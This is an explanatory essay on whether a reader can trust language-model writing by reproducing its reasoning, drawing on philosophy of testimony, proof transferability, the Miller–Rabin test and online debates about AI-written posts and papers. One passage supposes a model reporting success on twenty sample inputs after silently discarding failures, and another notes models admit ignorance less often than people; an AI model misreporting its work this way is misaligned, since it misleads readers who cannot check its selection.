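# Can a reader verify language-model writing by reproducing its reasoning?

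## What are the two ways a text can convince a reader?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People now use these programs to write proofs, research papers and reports, and someone then has to decide whether to believe the result. One proposal is that a reviewer can judge such a text like any other, by working through the argument and accepting it if it holds, regardless of who or what wrote it. How widely this proposal applies depends on the difference between seeing why something is true and taking someone's word for it.

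### Argument and testimony

Euclid's proof that the prime numbers never run out works entirely by showing. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so no prime on the list divides it. Every whole number above one has some prime divisor, however, so at least one prime must be missing from the list. A reader who follows this has no need to trust Euclid. She has reproduced the reasoning: she accepts each step because she sees that it follows, and not because the text says so. (The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's word for a proof of this sort is "transferable".)

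A sentence such as "the harbour froze in the winter of 1962" contains no reasoning for a reader to work through. If she believes it, she does so because someone vouches for it, which philosophers call testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the term for any case in which one person tells another something, and it distinguishes beliefs that come from being told from beliefs that a person deduces from other things she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that most people's knowledge of history, science and politics comes from being told, as does a traveller's belief that her hotel is three blocks down the road because a stranger said so. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something accepts responsibility for its truth. Other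 philosophers think a speaker's word is just one more piece of evidence.

With testimony, how a statement was produced can matter even when the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Fred, whom Wilma knows to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he makes it up but it happens to be true. Wilma has the same grounds for trusting Fred both times and ends up with the same true belief, yet it seems that she knows where Barney was only in the version where Fred knew it too. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking a speaker reliable or may trust him until she has a reason not to. On either view, Wilma loses her justification if she finds out that Fred invented the story. Her case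 for believing the sentence therefore depends partly on its provenance, meaning who or what produced it and how.

A reader who is given an argument can assess it herself instead of relying on the writer's word. Allen (2019), in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*, considers someone who hears that there is a compelling argument for some philosophical view. Until she hears the argument, she has only the other person's word that it is any good. Once she has heard it, Allen thinks she should believe that it supports its conclusion only on the basis of her own consideration, not on that person's word. Allen also distinguishes the origin of a belief from its justification. A student may take up an argument because her teacher praised it and still come to hold the conclusion on its merits.

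Allen discusses only philosophy, where he thinks nobody should accept a contested claim on testimony, and he leaves other disciplines open. His remark about arguments seems to apply to Euclid too. The ban on testimony is harder to extend, since he finds it reasonable to believe in black holes on a physicist's word, and most people who know that there are infinitely many primes probably learned it the same way. The same theorem can therefore reach one reader as an argument and another as testimony, depending on whether they work through the proof or take the result on trust.

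Most serious writing mixes the two. A paper might report that 12 of 200 patients who took a drug died, compared with 30 of 200 who took a placebo, and conclude that deaths were 60 per cent lower in the treated group. A reader can check the percentage and work out how likely such a gap would be by chance, but she cannot confirm from the text that there were 400 patients.

### A counterexample and a set of memories

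The distinction came up in an online dispute about writing by language models. TsviBT argued in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that readers want contact with the thinking behind the words, and that a language model's text has no such thinking behind it. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss reasoning and AI, and a commenter there proposed a thought experiment with two imaginary posts.

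One example would be a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. According to this conjecture, which is still open, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

From 12, for instance, the rule gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have tried every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ and found no exception, so a real one would make headlines. Checking it could be quite mechanical. If the number leads into a loop that never touches 1, anyone can confirm this by applying the rule until some value comes round again. She would want a computer for the job, since mathematicians have shown that any such loop must be more than 350 billion steps long, and she would be trusting her machine and her own few lines of code. She would not be trusting whoever posted the number. (A number that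 grew for ever would be a different matter, because no finite run could show that it never turns back, and its discoverer would owe readers a proof. The commenter specified a number that is easy to verify.)

The other post is a collection of first-person accounts of how human rights abuses happened in the Vietnam War, which someone gathered by interviewing veterans in nursing homes. If a language model wrote both posts, the number would be as valuable as before. The value of the recollections, in the commenter's words, "collapses utterly", because there were no interviews and nobody remembered anything. Some of the stories might match things that happened to somebody, but then they would be true in the way that Fred's story about Barney was true.

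The commenter was arguing against a view then circulating on the forum, that it is fine for a model to write a post if nobody can tell. Both cases count against this view. The number would still be fine if its origin were obvious, whereas even a perfect forgery would leave the recollections worthless.

Real posts fall between these ends. The post that started the discussion was by a forum member called Buck, who had generated it with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and then edited it heavily. It contained many harmless uses of "I think", but also statements about Buck's own life, such as having spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, and about what people he knew believed. The commenter singled out two of these statements as closer to the veterans' end. Buck then published the draft he had written before using the model, and it contained both statements word for word.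 This settled the concern about them because it gave readers evidence that Buck had written them himself, which they could not have got by rereading the finished post.

### How a language model produces text

Training on a very large body of existing writing adjusts the numbers inside a language model until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a passage. To write, the model takes the user's request, or prompt, calculates which words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) attributes the usually impeccable style of model writing to the training texts, most of which are well written. Those texts also include proofs, textbooks and worked solutions, so a likely continuation of a mathematics problem looks like someone working it out. Floridi, Morley and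 colleagues (2025), in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, argue that learned associations are enough to give text the appearance of abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that fits it best. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that researchers noticed in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. It adds that since 2024 companies have trained newer "reasoning models" to write out such steps unprompted and use them as further input before answering. Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe this as imitating thinking out loud, testing the paths that come out and then repeating.

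Language models also resemble people in the mistakes they make. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, by Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, tested 38 models on 383 logic problems and compared their wrong answers with the fallacies that one theory of human reasoning predicts. Models that scored higher on a public ranking of general ability tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predictions. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, but a trend in this direction is a problem for human readers, who may be prone to the same fallacies.

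Researchers disagree about whether language models reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval" from their training texts, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. A reader checking a proof can set this dispute aside at first, because Euclid's steps follow whichever view is right.

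Language models can produce correct and important arguments, so a reader also can't reject a proof just because a model wrote it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Answers to Erdős's problems have been among AI's greatest successes in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). But models also write wrong arguments in the same assured prose, which makes it hard for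 a reader to tell the two apart.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The proposal that a reviewer may judge a text by its argument and ignore where it came from is really a stack of three claims:

1. A text can evoke correct reasoning in a reader, whatever produced it.
2. Once a reader has reproduced the reasoning, provenance adds no evidence about whether the argument is sound.
3. Reviewers can therefore ignore provenance in practice.

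A text can evoke correct reasoning in a reader no matter what produced it. Suppose a program that strings words together at random happened to print Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Someone who read the printout could learn this result from it as well as she could from a textbook. The example leaves open how sure she should be that she followed the steps correctly, but that hardly matters when the proof has only four steps.

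Suppose a careful reader who has missed a bad step before works through a sixty-step proof and correctly judges that each step follows. If she then learns that the proof came from a program whose long proofs usually hide a division by zero somewhere in the middle, it would be sensible for her to check again. The source therefore gives her evidence even though the text has evoked correct reasoning in her. It would add nothing only if her check *screened off* the source, meaning that once she knew the result of the check, learning the source would give her no further evidence. Even if reproducing the reasoning is defined to exclude letting a bad step through, she cannot always tell from the inside whether she has reproduced it or only thinks she has, and the program's record is evidence about which is true.

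Even if a complete check would make a text's source irrelevant, reviewers can't always ignore who or what wrote it. A reviewer with a forty-page manuscript and two free evenings might work closely through three surprising lemmas (the intermediate results on which the main proof depends) and skim the routine calculations between them, because people who can prove such lemmas rarely slip on the routine parts. She formed that belief by reading human authors, and has no particular reason to think it holds if a language model wrote the manuscript. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer of the drug trial could redo every line of the arithmetic and still have only the authors' word for the 400 patients.

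## Can a text that nobody thought through still carry a sound argument?

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a reader with the relevant expertise will come to believe its conclusion just by considering its steps. She must already believe the premises, and she must accept each inference after considering it herself. If she also needs to know that the author is reliable, or how the author arrived at the steps, the proof is not transferable. The random program that happened to print Euclid's proof printed a transferable one, because the definition depends only on what is on the page and what the reader already knows.

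Published proofs usually leave out steps. Easwaran allows this as long as experts can fill the gaps without constructing much of their own. Fields differ in which gaps they accept, so a set theorist might accept "a straightforward application of the Axiom of Choice" where a number theorist would want the details. The missing steps also have to be valid, which agreement among experts doesn't guarantee. Easwaran notes that early nineteenth-century experts in real analysis (the theory behind calculus) arguably all reasoned badly in the same ways.

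He values transferability because mathematicians often know enough to doubt one another. A friend of his described the logician Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", since his conjectures kept turning out false but led people to good theorems. Whether or not that is fair to Zilber, a colleague who believed it would want to see his proofs and not just hear how confident he was. In mathematics, a reader can learn a great deal from someone she doesn't trust at all, though nobody could rely on this in the rest of life. Transferability also lets mathematicians go back through old proofs and find the mistakes if standards of rigour rise, which they couldn't do if some of the steps rested on an author's authority.

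Mathematicians still take a lot on trust, especially from outside their own specialities. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, originally had a proof of around 10,000 pages, and no one person had followed all of it. Easwaran claims only that a reader doesn't have to take any particular step on trust.

He was answering a puzzle from another philosopher, Don Fallis. Mathematicians publish proofs that have gaps, or that are so long they almost certainly contain errors, yet they don't accept "probabilistic proofs" as proofs even when the chance of a wrong answer is less than one in a billion. In the main example, a test for prime numbers, a reader can check everything on the page correctly and still come away with a false belief.

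### A calculation that anyone can repeat

A 300-digit number has far too many possible divisors for anyone to check whether it is prime by trying them all. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, is much quicker. To test an odd number *n*, you subtract 1 and halve the result *s* times, until you reach an odd number *d*. You then raise a smaller number, called the base, to the power *d* and find the remainder on dividing by *n*. If the remainder is 1 or *n* − 1, then *n* passes for that base. Otherwise, you square the remainder and divide by *n* again to get a new remainder, doing this up to *s* − 1 times. The number passes for that base if any of these new remainders is *n* − 1, and fails if none is.

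A prime passes for every base because any smaller base raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. So a single failure proves that *n* is composite rather than prime. Composite numbers also pass for some bases, but Rabin proved that each passes for at most a quarter of them. A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing for a randomly chosen base. Its chance of passing for 20 independently chosen bases is at most 4⁻²⁰, or about 9 in 10¹³.

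This is the chance that a composite number would pass. To get the chance that a number that has passed is composite, Easwaran multiplies it by the odds, before any testing, that the number is composite. About one in 690 numbers of 300 digits is prime, so for one picked at random those odds are roughly 690 to 1. After 20 passes, the chance that it is composite is at most about 6 in 10¹⁰.

The number 2,047 is composite (23 × 89), but it passes the test for base 2. Subtracting one and halving gives 1,023, which is odd, so 2,047 passes only if the base raised to the power 1,023 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2,046 when divided by 2,047. This is easy to check by hand for base 2, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1. Since 1,023 is 11 × 93, 2¹⁰²³ is the product of 93 copies of 2¹¹, so it also leaves a remainder of 1.

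An unscrupulous author could publish twenty bases for which 2,047 passes. The ten powers of two from 2 to 1,024 all work for the same reason. Subtracting each of these from 2,047 gives ten more (2,045, 2,043, 2,039 and so on), which all leave a remainder of 2,046. A reader could redo all twenty calculations without finding a mistake. If she thought the author had drawn the bases at random, she would conclude that a composite number had less than one chance in a trillion of producing this result. But only 242 of the 2,046 possible bases let 2,047 pass, and the author chose all twenty from those. Base 3 leaves a remainder of 1,565, which proves that 2,047 is composite.

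The reader reproduced every line and was still wrong, because the argument also depended on how the author chose the bases, which happened outside the text. He had to choose them without regard to the number. Studying the list more closely would not help her much because, as Easwaran points out, a fair draw is as likely to produce any one sequence of numbers as any other. Easwaran also considers having everyone use a fixed public list, such as successive strings of digits from π. An author could then no longer choose bases to suit the number, but could sometimes choose a number to suit the bases, for instance if the theorem only needed some member of a large set to be prime.

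By contrast, the failure for base 3 proves that 2,047 is composite, whether someone tried 3 at random, on a hunch or after the number had passed the test for a hundred other bases. The same test can therefore produce a transferable proof that a number is composite and a non-transferable argument that it is prime.

This puts a condition on the claim that provenance adds nothing once a reader has reproduced the reasoning. The claim can hold only if the argument has no premise about how its own parts came to be there. Plenty of writing by language models does have one. If a model writes that a piece of software gave the right answer on twenty sample inputs, a reader can run all twenty and get the same answers, but how much they tell her about the other inputs depends on whether the model tried two hundred and kept the ones that worked. (A one-sided selection of good arguments can mislead in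 much the same way.)

### Could the reader choose her own bases?

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that a reader doesn't need the author's bases. She can draw her own and repeat the test until she is satisfied. His example is 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1, a number of more than two million digits, for which an author need only tell readers that Miller–Rabin will convince them it is prime. The bases the author used are a historical detail, like the fact that a lemma was first proved in a different way, and no one expects a reader to verify such details by thinking about them.

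Jackson compares readers rerunning a random test to readers filling an ordinary gap in a proof. If a proof uses the fact that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader might cross-multiply and get 39 and 40, while another compares 0.300 with 0.307. Their arguments differ, but nobody considers this a flaw in the proof. Easwaran had already objected that readers who rerun the test would have new evidence, not the author's argument. Jackson thinks this objection begs the question, because it assumes that authors may use random trials and readers may not.

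He seems to be right that the reader can convince herself without trusting the author, but she does it by replacing the twenty published calculations with ones whose history she knows. Repeating the author's calculations would never have shown that 2,047 is composite. Random bases would show it very quickly, since each lets 2,047 pass only about 12 per cent of the time, and three in a row would do so less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

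Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that his earlier papers left a gap by considering only what proofs do for individual mathematicians. He agrees that the goals of the whole community matter, but he argues that the goals that transferability serves still don't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Transferability may not be a strict condition for acceptance anyway, since mathematicians also accept some proofs with mistakes that take real work to repair. A reviewer can set aside what journals ought to publish. The definition of transferability is still useful to her for judging whether a particular argument could convince her without any trust in its source.

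### Marks that nobody meant

All this assumes that the text expresses propositions. Some philosophers and critics would deny that it does if nobody meant anything by the marks. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line resembling Winston Churchill. Putnam thinks the line does not depict Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and did not intend to draw him. He says the same of an ant that accidentally traces the letters of Churchill's name.

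The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels described a similar case in *Against Theory* (1982). Someone walking on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand, and then a wave leaves the next stanza beneath it. They argue that if the walker decides the sea did this by accident, she should conclude that the marks only resemble words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, makes the same point about language models. People automatically interpret what they read by imagining what someone meant, even when no one meant anything. On this view, the coherence of a model's text comes from the reader.

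One could answer that language models, unlike ants and waves, learned to use words from text that people meant. That may be enough to give their output a meaning, but the point is disputed. A defender of the reader's check doesn't need it, because a reader can prove a theorem from a drawing that, by Putnam's standard, depicts nothing. Suppose the sea leaves a large square in the sand with a smaller, tilted square inside it, so that each corner of the small square divides a side of the large one into lengths *a* and *b*. Between the two squares are four right-angled triangles with short sides *a* and *b*, and their long side *c* is also the side of the small square. The large square has area (*a* + *b*)², or *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². The small square and the four triangles together fill the large one, so its area is also *c*² + 2*ab*. So *a*² + *b*² = *c*², and a walker who works this out has proved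 Pythagoras's theorem.

When a diagram helps someone follow a proof, her justification for believing the theorem comes from her own grasp of the steps. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, describe the traditional view that such diagrams only help a person get the right ideas in mind. On this view, if she later found out that she had hallucinated the diagram, she would be no less justified in believing the theorem, and the same would be true if the ideas had just popped into her head. They contrast this with Ben, whose friend Mary tells him there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there, however well he understands the claim.

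The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to form a belief partly because they recognise that intention. Easwaran mentions that proofs are awkward for this account, because a reader who accepts the premises will be convinced whatever the author intended. Stephen Schiffer drew the ironic conclusion that if Grice was right, Grice had meant almost nothing by his own article on meaning. One can read this as a fault in Grice's theory, but it also shows that a reader can learn from a text's argument even when the text's meaning is in dispute.

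So even if the objection is correct about meaning, a machine's proof could still justify a reader's belief. But this reply doesn't cover sentences like Mary's, and a paper about a drug trial contains many of them.

It also leaves open how much of the argument was in the text to begin with. The walker had to supply the algebra herself. If the sea had left only the word "primes", this might have reminded her of Euclid's proof, but nobody would say that the word contained it. Many cases fall in between. Suppose a machine-written proof cites "the lemma above" when there are two lemmas above, and only one of them makes the step work. A human author would usually have had one of them in mind, and a reader could ask him which. If nobody had anything in mind, the reader can only choose the lemma that works. This doesn't weaken her justification, because the argument she ends up with is good. But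 if she has to do it on every page, she is writing the proof herself and should not credit the text with it. Easwaran's condition that readers shouldn't have to construct much of their own seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though it is vague.

A more serious difficulty is that a reader's understanding of a step can justify her in accepting it only if she really understands it, and, as with the sixty-step proof, she can't always tell whether she does. Early nineteenth-century analysts presumably felt they could see that their conclusions followed.

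### Proofs too long to keep in mind

Nobody holds a long proof in mind all at once. By page thirty, a reader relies on her memory of having checked page four, and she might be misremembering. If relying on memory amounts to trusting a source, then even a careful reader accepts something like testimony from her earlier self.

The philosopher Tyler Burge considered this problem as it applies to computers. The four-colour theorem is that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month of computing time. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, because they relied on the claim that carefully written programs tend to give true answers. Burge disagreed in a 1998 lecture. *Apriori Knowledge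 in an Era of Computational Opacity*, by Duede and Davey, sets out and defends his view.

On Burge's view, someone who remembers proving a lemma may rely on it without first testing her memory. She infers the next step from the lemma, not from a premise about how good her memory is, which is why mathematicians don't discuss their memories in their papers. Her entitlement is *a priori*, meaning that its force doesn't come from the senses, but she can lose it if she finds she misremembered. Duede and Davey think Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way. The program did what they would have done, only faster, and they could in principle say at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing.

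Burge did not extend this to every reliable source. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If she has always been right before, people have good inductive grounds for believing her next theorem, but they lack the sort of warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey put language models in the same position. People know how to train them, but can't say what procedure a trained model uses to get from a question to an answer. If a model just announces that a theorem is true, the only evidence for the theorem is the track record of the model that produced it.

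The situation changes if the model also produces something that a person can check. Duede and Davey describe a 2023 result about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, where no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points. Researchers had a language model write programs to build cap sets, scored the results, and fed good programs back to the model to improve, until one program produced a set of 512. Any two points in the grid determine the third point on their line, so checking the set means taking each of its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point isn't in the set, which doesn't require knowing why the model wrote the program. For proofs too long for anyone to read, Duede and Davey recommend a separate checking program whose workings people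 do understand.

Burge had earlier made the bolder claim that hearing something from another person can also give *a priori* knowledge. He thought that hearing the words, like seeing a diagram, gets the idea across but adds nothing to the justification. If so, argument and testimony would differ much less. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues that his view of when perception counts as evidence was too narrow. On her reading, he required either that someone consciously reason from what she perceives to what she believes, or that her belief be about the very thing she perceives. Malmgren's counterexample is a professor's three-year-old daughter who sees that the lights are on in his office and believes that he is in there. The girl makes no conscious inference, and her belief is about her father and not about the lights, but seeing them is plainly part of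 her justification.

Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, adds that people generally believe what they have heard partly because somebody said it. If Max says that Bettie likes chocolate cake, a hearer's reason for believing it is that he said so, which she can know only through her senses. A written proof, by contrast, gives a reader reasons that hold whether or not anyone wrote them down. Malmgren doesn't think her argument rules out *a priori* knowledge that relies on memory, so a long proof can still provide it.

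Burge eventually gave up the claim about testimony and came to regard it as "a large mistake", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. He had noticed that a hearer can be entitled to a belief even when she has misperceived the words, and had inferred that the entitlement didn't rest on perception. He later decided that such entitlement was possible only because people presume on a massive scale that their senses are reliable. His critics had not found this problem. It may also weaken what he said about computers, since someone has to read the printout, but it doesn't affect a reader who works through a proof for herself.

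### The opponent built into a proof

Proofs may work on distrustful readers because people first designed them to. In *Deductive proofs*, Dutilh Novaes (2012) traces them to a kind of debate in ancient Greece in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and the other tried to stop him. The opponent granted certain premises at the start, then looked for a counterexample to each step, a situation in which the step's premises were true and its conclusion false. When people began to write such arguments down, they had no live opponent, so they had to make every step withstand any counterexample an opponent might raise. Dutilh Novaes calls this the "built-in opponent". She thinks it explains why testimony has no place in a proof, since neither side in a debate would take the other's word for anything.

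The strongest case for ignoring where an argument came from rests on this kind of debate. An opponent accepts a conclusion because she granted the premises and could not fault the steps. She never relied on the speaker's honesty or skill, so she still has the same reasons to accept the conclusion if she learns that the speaker was a language model, or the sea. Ben is in a different position because his only reason was Mary's word.

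The case depends on the reader actually doing the opponent's job well. She can mistake failing to think of a counterexample for seeing that there can't be one, particularly late in a long proof. Dutilh Novaes gives an example of the job done properly. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, and other mathematicians immediately looked for the flaw. Terence Tao soon found one, and Nelson withdrew the claim. The mathematicians had an unusually strong reason to look, because almost all of them were sure that the conclusion was false. They would probably have challenged an equally flawed proof much less if they had expected its conclusion to be true.

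## What does a reader lose when no person stands behind a text?

When Terence Tao found the flaw in Edward Nelson's proof, Nelson could consider the objection and withdraw his claim. If a language model had written the proof and the person who posted it didn't understand it, the objection would have been just as valid, but nobody could have answered it or conceded. This hardly matters for a proof, since a false step is false whether or not the author admits it. It matters more for other writing, and TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* is mostly a list of reasons why.

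### What an author puts behind a claim

TsviBT argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and how she should treat the person who published it, depend on the process that produced it, even when two people reason in different ways and happen to publish exactly the same words. TsviBT is responding to the idea that text screens off thought, meaning that the thinking behind the words can't make any difference to a reader who sees only the words.

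In the comments, TsviBT compared this to the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3, which is empty. Suppose the host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick. If the prize is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others and would have chosen door 3 half the time. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and the contestant should switch. If the host instead opened one of the other two doors at random, he was equally likely to open door 3 in both cases, so switching gains her nothing, even though she sees the same thing. The twenty bases for 2,047 were misleading in a similar way, because what they showed depended on how the author had picked them.

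Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so TsviBT wants anyone who makes a public claim to stake some reputation on it. Readers keep rough track of who has been right about what, and might trust one friend on mathematics and another on photography. These records are useless if an author can excuse a false claim as model output.

Readers also need to trace claims back to whoever first made them. In TsviBT's example, David thinks people should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got this from Eve. Suppose David treats one such report as multiplying the odds that Alice is dishonest by four. Two independent reports would multiply them by sixteen, but two copies of Eve's report would still multiply them by four. TsviBT thinks model text makes such tracing hopeless because it consists of unsourced summaries of what people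 generally say. A person asked about crop rotation will also usually admit it if she doesn't know, and TsviBT found models much less likely to do so.

All of this matters because the reader can't determine for herself whether a claim is true. Elsewhere in the essay, TsviBT also wants to talk with the author, to ask her for examples, what possibilities she discarded and what still confuses her, and to learn how she thinks and whether they share goals. Even a mistaken text can be valuable if its author was struggling to express something true, since a reader may be able to work out what she meant. A reader of model-written text would lose these things even if every sentence were correct. She would also lose them if models turned out to have minds, because, as TsviBT points out, the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

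The main reply was that the thesis should specify what sort of text it covers. A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* wrote that most text says something about the world, and that how well it matches the world matters much more than what produced it. The commenter would happily read a future model's plain-language version of a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, its code for an unfamiliar fractal, or its forecasts on subjects where it had been shown to beat human experts. TsviBT answered that this left out people who stake their reputations on claims that are hard to verify.

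A reader doesn't need to trust the fractal's source, because anyone can run the code. But a reader who relies on the forecasts is trusting the model's record, so she has to know that this model made them. The commenter also wanted to be told what the model had contributed, even when its involvement was welcome.

Another commenter objected that if the thought process matters more than the words, then *ad hominem* attacks are good reasoning. The objection is fair for arguments, since readers can judge them by their steps, but much weaker for testimony. Courts cross-examine witnesses because the words alone don't settle whether to believe them.

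A person can also stand behind words she didn't write. TsviBT doubts that this is much use, arguing that someone who hasn't investigated a surprising claim in a model's text shouldn't post the text, and that someone who has could write something better herself. One reply was that making a text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. Another described someone who posts a model's summary of a document with a note saying that she has reviewed the summary closely and thinks it is good. The note is plainly her testimony, and readers can hold her to it.

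### Deciding what deserves an evening

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave a reason to care about authorship that applies even to pure argument. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes it at length from his blog post on why he doesn't want model-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject model-written papers. Although he agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, he says readers have little time and often can't judge the finer points of subjects even slightly outside their own. They therefore need what he calls evidence about evidence, some sign that an argument will be worth assessing. He counts a human expert's authorship as such a sign, even if a model would have produced exactly the same text.

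His claim is less paradoxical than it sounds, because it is mostly about a reader who hasn't checked the argument yet. She has to decide whether to start checking, and then which details to trust and which to look up. Someone could accept this and still hold that authorship adds nothing after a complete check, but readers completely check at most a small part of what they read.

Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to treat human authorship as a good sign. The first is that experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. The second is that approving a model's draft is different work from finding the words oneself, because it is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. A commenter called Matt questioned Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. That claim could go out of date, and if model-written papers were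 one day better on average, the same reasoning would favour them.

For now, an anecdote supports Schwitzgebel. Easwaran told Daily Nous readers about a conversation with someone who worked on AI proofs at OpenAI and had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen contained apparently correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because some of the correct ones were so badly written. A mathematician who gave each paper two hours would spend about 200 hours for every one worth reading.

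Several people in the thread thought the argument was weaker for journals than for emails. Dale Miller said that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that papers vary dramatically in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller accepted this for authors whose work he knew, but he wasn't sure he should prefer a paper by a human he had never heard of to one by a model.

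Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about expert word choice but opposed turning that view into a rule. He argued that journals would have to rely on pledges and editors' hunches because there is no public way to verify who wrote a paper. This would favor authors the editors already trusted and weaken anonymous review.

Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. Kris Rhodes thought this was the wrong question, because a reader has only a computer's *claim* to have solved it. Rhodes's answer to whether that claim was worth reading was "a hard no". That answer went out of date in November, when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. But the distinction between a solution and a claim to have one is still sound, because a mathematician has to decide whether to open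 a paper before she knows whether it contains a solution.

How much the author matters at this stage depends on how much work it takes to check the text. Braham pointed to an earlier case, in which Alpöge used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Mathematicians went straight to checking it. Testing an explicit counterexample takes little work, as it would with the imagined Collatz number, but checking a forty-page philosophical argument takes a lot. Patrick Lin added that people who write with AI can produce such arguments faster than anyone can answer them. He thinks a reader with too much to get through may reasonably skip them all.

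### Hard passages

Another commenter, Meme, had been giving Claude half-written papers to see what it would produce. Some of Claude's reasoning was hard to follow, and Meme had no confidence that it made sense or was worth trying to understand. Before AI, Meme had nearly always assumed that a difficult passage was coherent and worth the struggle. Jessie Ewesmont, who had always worked at difficult texts on the assumption that their authors must have meant something, had noticed the same change.

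Bryan Cantrill had already described this assumption, that the writer has worked harder than the reader has to, in a document on the use of language models at Oxide, a computer company. Manson quotes the rest of the passage in *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing*. Cantrill says that a reader who struggles with an idea can therefore assume that the writer understood it, and should make some effort to understand it too. If a model wrote the prose, the person who published it may not even have read it. A lucky reader gets an obvious error, which she can quickly discard, but an unlucky one gets a puzzle whose pieces don't fit "because there is in fact no puzzle at all".

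The presumption also affects what a reader should conclude when she gets stuck. Suppose that within an hour she can work out a sound but difficult passage seven times out of ten, and can never work out one that makes no sense. If 95 per cent of the difficult passages by authors she reads are sound, then after a fruitless hour the chance that this one is sound is still about 85 per cent, and she should probably assume that the fault is hers and try again. If only 60 per cent of a model's difficult passages are sound, the chance after the same hour is about 31 per cent. She may well be right to give up, although she will sometimes abandon a good argument by doing so.

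### What checking the reasoning can't supply

A reader can rebuild an argument from its premises, but many premises, like the 400 patients in the drug trial, are about events that happened somewhere else. Running another trial would give her new evidence, but it wouldn't show that the first one took place.

Experiences are even harder to replace. A historian can look for other veterans, but she can't repeat what one of them went through. Ordinary essays are also full of small reports that only the author can supply, such as that a result surprised her or an explanation felt wrong. These reports often help a reader decide where to look more closely, but only if they are true.

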